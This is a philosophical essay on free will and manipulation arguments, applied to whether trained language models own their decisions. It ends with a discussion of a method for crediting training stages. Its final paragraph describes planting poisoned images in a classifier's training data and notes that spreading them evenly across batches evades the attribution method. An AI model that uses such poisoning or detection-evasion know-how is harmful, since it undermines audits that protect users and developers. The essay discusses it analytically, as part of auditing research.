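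A libertarian may object that what matters is control, not accuracy. Kane holds that an agent with open alternatives has a kind of control that a determined agent lacks, because the agent can exercise it in either direction. A radium source would leave both verdicts open to the refund system. But the system's processing of the letter only makes one verdict more probable than the other. Nothing in the system influences the draw after that, so leaving both verdicts open doesn't give it another way to affect the result.

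Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a choice to chance. A player of rock, paper, scissors who follows any rule will lose to an opponent who works it out, while one who picks each option at random a third of the time will at least break even on average. A shop with one replacement lamp and two equally deserving customers might fairly draw lots. In both cases, randomness serves the goals of whoever chooses to use it. A language model could choose chance in the same way if it called a random number generator because two claims were equal. In ordinary sampling, by contrast, the operator sets the temperature, and the same setting applies whether or not the decision should be left to chance.

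## An agent made by someone else: origins and ownership

The developers of a language model choose its training text, the behaviour they reward and often the character they want it to have, as well as its temperature. People don't choose their genes or early upbringing either, yet we usually treat an adult's decisions as the adult's own. So a model's decisions may not be its developers' decisions just because the developers made these choices.

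Explanation, ownership and responsibility are separate matters. The explanation lies in the machine if its own process accounts for the decision better than anything outside it. The decision is the machine's own if the dispositions behind it belong to the machine, so that nobody else is acting through it. The machine is responsible if it deserves praise or blame for the decision. A calculator's circuits explain why it shows 56 when someone enters 7 times 8, but the calculator deserves no credit. A toddler who throws a cup makes a decision of her own, but hardly deserves blame.

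Philosophers have examined ownership and responsibility largely through stories about people whom someone else designed or altered.

### A theft planned thirty years ahead

In a story by Mele, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic world and knows its laws and its complete present state. She assembles a fertilised egg, or zygote, atom by atom, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. In later versions, the act is stealing a wallet. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, quotes Mele's description of Ernie as a mentally healthy man with excellent self-control, who deliberates on good information and acts because he judges it best. Mele's argument is:

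1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic world, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the origin of Ernie's zygote and that of any normal zygote in a deterministic world.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not accept the zygote argument's conclusion, as John Martin Fischer notes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. De Marco and Cyr (2024) add in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that the argument needs a further premise to show that determinism is the reason nobody in a deterministic world is free, rather than only that nobody in such a world is free.

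### Professor Plum in four versions

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in smaller steps. In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and only the origin of his selfishness differs.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him when he was too young to resist |
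| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world |

McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, lists the conditions for free action that Plum meets in every case. He feels no irresistible desire and does not act out of character. On reflection, he endorses the desire he acts on. He responds to reasons in a stable, sane pattern, and he can regulate his conduct by moral reasons. These conditions come from four leading compatibilist theories. Pereboom then argues:

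1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. Case 2 adds a delay between the manipulation and the killing, which makes no difference to responsibility.
3. Case 3 replaces strange causes with familiar ones, which makes no difference either.
4. In Case 4, deterministic causes operate everywhere and not only in Plum's training, which again makes no difference.
5. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and determinism rules out responsibility.

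In Pereboom's original Case 1, the neuroscientists produced each of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Critics objected that this Plum was not an agent, and Pereboom revised the case.

Researchers already do something similar to Case 1 when they reverse a language model's choice by altering its internal state. Training a model to produce an intended result is closer to Case 2.

### Hard and soft replies

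In McKenna's terms, a compatibilist takes a hard line by replying that the manipulated person may be responsible after all. A compatibilist who takes a soft line accepts that this person is not responsible, but finds a relevant difference from someone with an ordinary history. McKenna favours the hard line because the soft line tends to work only temporarily. An opponent can usually rewrite the story so that Plum meets whatever condition the compatibilist says he fails to meet.

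McKenna works through Pereboom's series in reverse, starting with Case 4, where Plum had a normal moral development and can feel remorse, resentment and gratitude. Someone who has not yet taken a side should not assume that Plum is or isn't responsible in this case. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, the question is also open in Case 1. McKenna therefore concludes only that it is not clear that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.

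The argument can run through the cases in either direction, so the dispute is about which starting point to trust. Pereboom seems to have the advantage, because he starts from a judgement that many people share, while McKenna starts from the absence of one. McKenna therefore needs a reason to distrust the judgement about Case 1. Perhaps people blame the neuroscientists and wrongly infer that Plum is not to blame. De Marco and Cyr test this idea with a case in which an electromagnetic storm passes over the house of Natalie, a kind woman, and changes her values while she sleeps. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so anyone who excuses her can't be reacting to a manipulator.

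McKenna also suggests that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary life and become unclear in cases far removed from it. Some new parents and religious converts change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. This weakens Case 1, though parents and converts usually keep more of their old values than Natalie did.

Manipulation also seems to excuse people in worlds without determinism. In another case that De Marco and Cyr report, manipulators give a kind woman called Paru murderous values. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. If she is not responsible for the killing, the manipulation excuses her even though she had alternatives.

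### Present structure or history

Harry Frankfurt went furthest in denying that the origin of someone's state of mind affects how freely they act. He thought freedom depends on the person's state of mind around the time of the act, especially on whether they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Kane objects by citing *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. The members are satisfied with themselves and have the desires they want to have, so they meet Frankfurt's conditions. Kane thinks they still lack free will in a deeper sense, because the community's founders created their purposes.

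Mele's story of Sally is a harder case for Frankfurt. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erase her values overnight and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys killing and deliberately made himself wholehearted about it. She wakes up with a desire to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but it fits all her present values, so she makes a plan and kills him. Her own reasoning explains the killing as well as Chuck's reasoning explains his. Frankfurt has to treat Sally and Chuck alike, but most people would say that the values behind what Sally did are not hers, and so that a person does not own an action just because her own reasoning explains it.

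Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. On their account, people are responsible when they act from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. They make it their own, usually while growing up, by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of praise and blame. They must also base this view of themselves on evidence, which should rule out cases where a manipulator simply implants it.

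A historical account doesn't have to excuse every designed agent. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer considers Plum responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1. An agent designed from the beginning can still grow up and take ownership of the way he reasons, an opportunity that direct intervention in the middle of his life does not give him.

Frankfurt's view gives no reason to distinguish between two language models with identical weights, even if one was trained and the other had its weights typed in by an engineer. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, the weights would not determine who owns the decisions, even though they determine the output probabilities. A model's first training resembles the design of Ernie, since random weights contain no earlier values to erase. Secretly retraining a model already in use is more like what happened to Sally,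 provided the model had something worth calling values. A model could learn to write "I take responsibility for my decisions" because developers rewarded that sentence, but learning it that way would not meet the condition about evidence.

### A regress that reaches humans too

Galen Strawson's argument makes no use of manipulators:

1. People act as they do because of how they are, including their desires, values and ways of thinking.
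2. To be ultimately responsible for an act, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for how they are.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of desires and values they already had.
4. They must then be ultimately responsible for those earlier desires and values, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

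Chance doesn't stop the regress, because a random change in someone's character is not something they chose.

According to McKenna, arguments of this kind rest on the demand that the agent make a necessary contribution to the act, and that nothing independent of the agent was ever sufficient for that contribution. He objects that this demand only states what incompatibilists already believe, so it can't be used to persuade anyone else. Pereboom accepts a similar demand but treats it as a conclusion from his four cases.

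If Strawson is right, neither a language model nor a person can be the ultimate origin of their decisions. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training games, but it is no exception, because it started from random weights and rules that people wrote. Anyone who thinks that people own their decisions and models don't must base that distinction on something less demanding than ultimate origination.

### The strongest cause as the source

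The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias defend the soft line and propose a less demanding condition, which they take from the interventionist theory of causation. In their version of Mele's story, Diana designs Manny to steal a wallet, while Danny is born in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. The two men lead the same life, and at thirty each finds a wallet with $500 in it, deliberates and keeps the money. Each man's decision causes his theft, since changing the decision would have prevented it. Deery and Nahmias nevertheless argue that only Danny is the source of his theft.

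Their definition compares two causes, X and W, of the same event Y. X has a stronger invariant relation to Y if it meets both conditions:

1. With the background held fixed, the relation between X and Y predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the relation between W and Y does under interventions on W.
2. It also continues to predict Y across a wider range of relevant changes in the background.

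An event's source is whichever of its causes has the strongest such relation to it, and causes can tie. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call the first condition reliability and the second stability. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person can be fully free and responsible only if the source of the act lies in the person's own deliberation.

Danny would have kept the money in the rain, or if the wallet had been a different colour. He would not have kept it if a police officer had appeared, or if an exciting call from his sister had distracted him. Diana foresees the call and arranges for Manny to switch off his phone earlier that day. Suppose we consider ten possible disturbances of this kind, with invented numbers:

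| Cause of the theft | Disturbances in which the theft still follows |
|---|---|
| Diana's decision that Manny will steal | 10 |
| Manny's decision to steal | 8 |
| Danny's decision to steal | 8 |
| An event shortly before Danny's birth | 1 |

Manny's theft is most strongly related to Diana's decision, while Danny's is most strongly related to his own. Determinism guarantees that the distant past leads to Danny's theft if everything else is exactly as it was, but after a small change the same past event would probably lead to something else. Diana would respond to such a change by adjusting her plan to reach the same result. Danny had an ordinary upbringing. His parents may have made him selfish, but they had no plan for him to steal the wallet and would not have compensated for the sister's call.

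The comparison depends on how we describe what Diana did. The philosopher Marius Usher objects that she acted thirty years before the theft, so she could do nothing about rain on the day. Tierney and Glick answer that if it was going to rain, she would have planned for it. Their answer is right if the cause is her decision that Manny should steal. If the cause is the exact arrangement of atoms in the zygote, its link to the theft is probably as fragile as the link from any other event thirty years before.

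If the same zygote comes from a machine that nobody built, no intention keeps the outcome fixed. In that case, Deery and Nahmias accept that Manny can be responsible, which is a hard-line reply. Tierney and Glick doubt that this makes Deery and Nahmias's account more systematic than other soft-line replies.

Deery and Nahmias also argue, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that Diana could not exist in a world with physical laws like ours. They imagine 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall, with the last one set to switch on a sign. A solar flare leaves the sun as the first domino falls and disables the switch just before the last one reaches it. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare at the start, because no information travels faster than light. To be certain about Manny, Diana would likewise need to know about events up to thirty light years away.

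This defence doesn't extend to language models. A supplier that wants a certain answer to a certain prompt can run the trained model on that prompt a thousand times and train it further until the answer appears, so the supplier doesn't need to predict the effect of training.

### Bosses, potholes and blame

Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can favour different causes. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to the murder, because she can choose among many methods and days, while the boss can choose only whether to hire someone and whom. The boss's decision is more stable, because without his orders a cold or a good film might have kept the assassin at home, and if she fails, he can hire someone else.

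The definition doesn't rank the two conditions, so neither decision is the source and neither person can be responsible, which is absurd. If meeting one condition were enough, both would be sources. But Manny's decision is as reliable as Diana's, so he would count as a source too, and the difference between him and Danny would disappear. If stability took priority, the assassin would escape blame. A distracted driver who crashed at a pothole would also escape blame if the pothole would have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions than the distraction.

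Making sourcehood a matter of degree doesn't solve the problem. In the table, Manny's decision and Danny's have the same strength, so the two would be equally responsible. Manny would be less responsible only if shares of responsibility had to add up to a fixed total. Tierney and Glick reject dividing responsibility this way, and Torek observes that responsibility typically multiplies when several people pursue a goal together.

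If we instead count the boss's order among the assassin's reasons, her decision is at least as stable as his. She is then the only source, and the boss escapes blame. Tierney and Glick add that if we describe the causes so as to get the right verdict about responsibility, the account can no longer explain that verdict.

These objections weaken the link between sourcehood and responsibility much more than they weaken the idea of a source. Tierney and Glick themselves think the account can identify effective places to intervene. For example, filling the pothole may be the best way to prevent crashes, whoever was at fault.

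### Three trained models

Suppose three suppliers each provide the shop with a model. The first supplier dislikes a certain customer and trains its model to answer "refuse" to her letter about a cracked lamp. The second trains its model on many varied claims, and the model approves a refund for a cracked aquarium, an item absent from its training data. The third model, asked how long customers have to return goods, repeats a memorised passage from another shop's terms that allows fourteen days.

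If the models are clear examples of their kind, changing one factor at a time should give these results:

| Model | What changes the output | What leaves it the same | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained answer | The supplier wants a different answer | Better reasons in the letter | The supplier's decision |
| Broad training | The aquarium arrives intact | Removing any one training example | The model's assessment of the letter |
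| Memorised passage | Every copy of the passage says "thirty days" | The prompt states that this shop allows thirty days | The passage |

A test of the first model has to keep the customer's name, or whatever else identifies her, in the letter. Otherwise the model may assess the letter on its merits. Researchers might find an internal feature that responds to her name, suppress it and see the verdict change to "approve". The machine's process would then explain the refusal as firmly as it explains a planned rhyme. But the refusal would still carry out the supplier's decision, because the supplier would have retrained any model that did not refuse.

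The second model is harder to classify because its supplier may have wanted a lenient model and kept training until it got one. In that case, the supplier's aim has a stable relation to the model's general leniency, but a weaker relation to the difference between a cracked and an intact aquarium, which nobody had in mind. When Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a judge, its labels likewise depended on a fact in the prompt.

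The third model's answer depends on a passage of text, but nobody intended the passage to produce that answer, just as nobody intends a pothole to cause a crash. The answer is therefore hard to count as the model's own decision, although nobody is acting through the model either.

Only the second model can reasonably be said to own its decision, and the case for saying so is weaker if ownership requires the history that Fischer and Ravizza describe. Even full ownership would not make the model responsible. Pereboom holds that someone deserves blame for an act only if they did it freely and knew it was wrong. List also requires a capacity for moral thought, and Keshet requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Showing that a verdict depends on the crack in an aquarium does not establish that the model meets any of these conditions.

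### Credit for a stage of training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, often in different teams or companies. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a way to measure how much each stage contributed to an output. They define the credit of a stage S as

credit(S) = γ(x, W) − γ(x, W₋S)

Here γ measures performance on the input x, for example as the log-probability of the correct answer. W are the final weights, and W₋S are the weights that training would have produced if it had skipped the updates in stage S. Positive credit means the stage improved performance.

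The method avoids retraining by using a record of the original run. It takes each update's change to the weights, estimates how later updates carried that change forward, and calculates its effect on the final output. A stage's credit is the sum of the effects of its updates. The calculation includes the size of the training steps and other settings as well as the data, so, like MAGIC, the method applies to one particular model.

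In one test, the researchers removed every image of the digit 4 from the training data of a small network, then inserted a single 4 at one step. The method correctly gave that step a high score for recognising 4s. Another test used a model that had to identify blonde people in photographs, in which hair colour was entangled with gender. The researchers divided training into ten stages. When they retrained the model without the two stages that contributed most to predicting gender, the log-likelihood for gender fell by 0.113. When they instead skipped the stage with the most negative score, it rose by 0.086.

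Across the tests with digits, the estimates had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the results of retraining. In a three-stage test with photographs, the correlation was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. The theory also suggests that the effects of early stages are harder to estimate, since the limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. For language models, the estimates may therefore be least accurate for the first stage, in which the models learn from general text. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for large models.

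The true credits don't have to add up to the probability being explained. Suppose the refund model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70, which would fall to 0 without the general training and to 0.10 without the later training on instructions. The two stages then have credits of 0.70 and 0.60, which total 1.30. Both are high because neither stage raises the probability much without the other. For the same reason, high credit for training doesn't reduce the credit for the model's own computation, which is also necessary for the verdict.

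These figures don't establish blame either. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a tool for auditing and diagnosis, and the people responsible for a stage that lowered performance may have taken every reasonable care. In another experiment, they planted images meant to make a classifier misbehave. The method was worse at identifying the batches that contained these images when they were spread evenly through training than when they were concentrated in a few batches. An attacker who spread them out to avoid detection would deserve at least as much blame as one who didn't.
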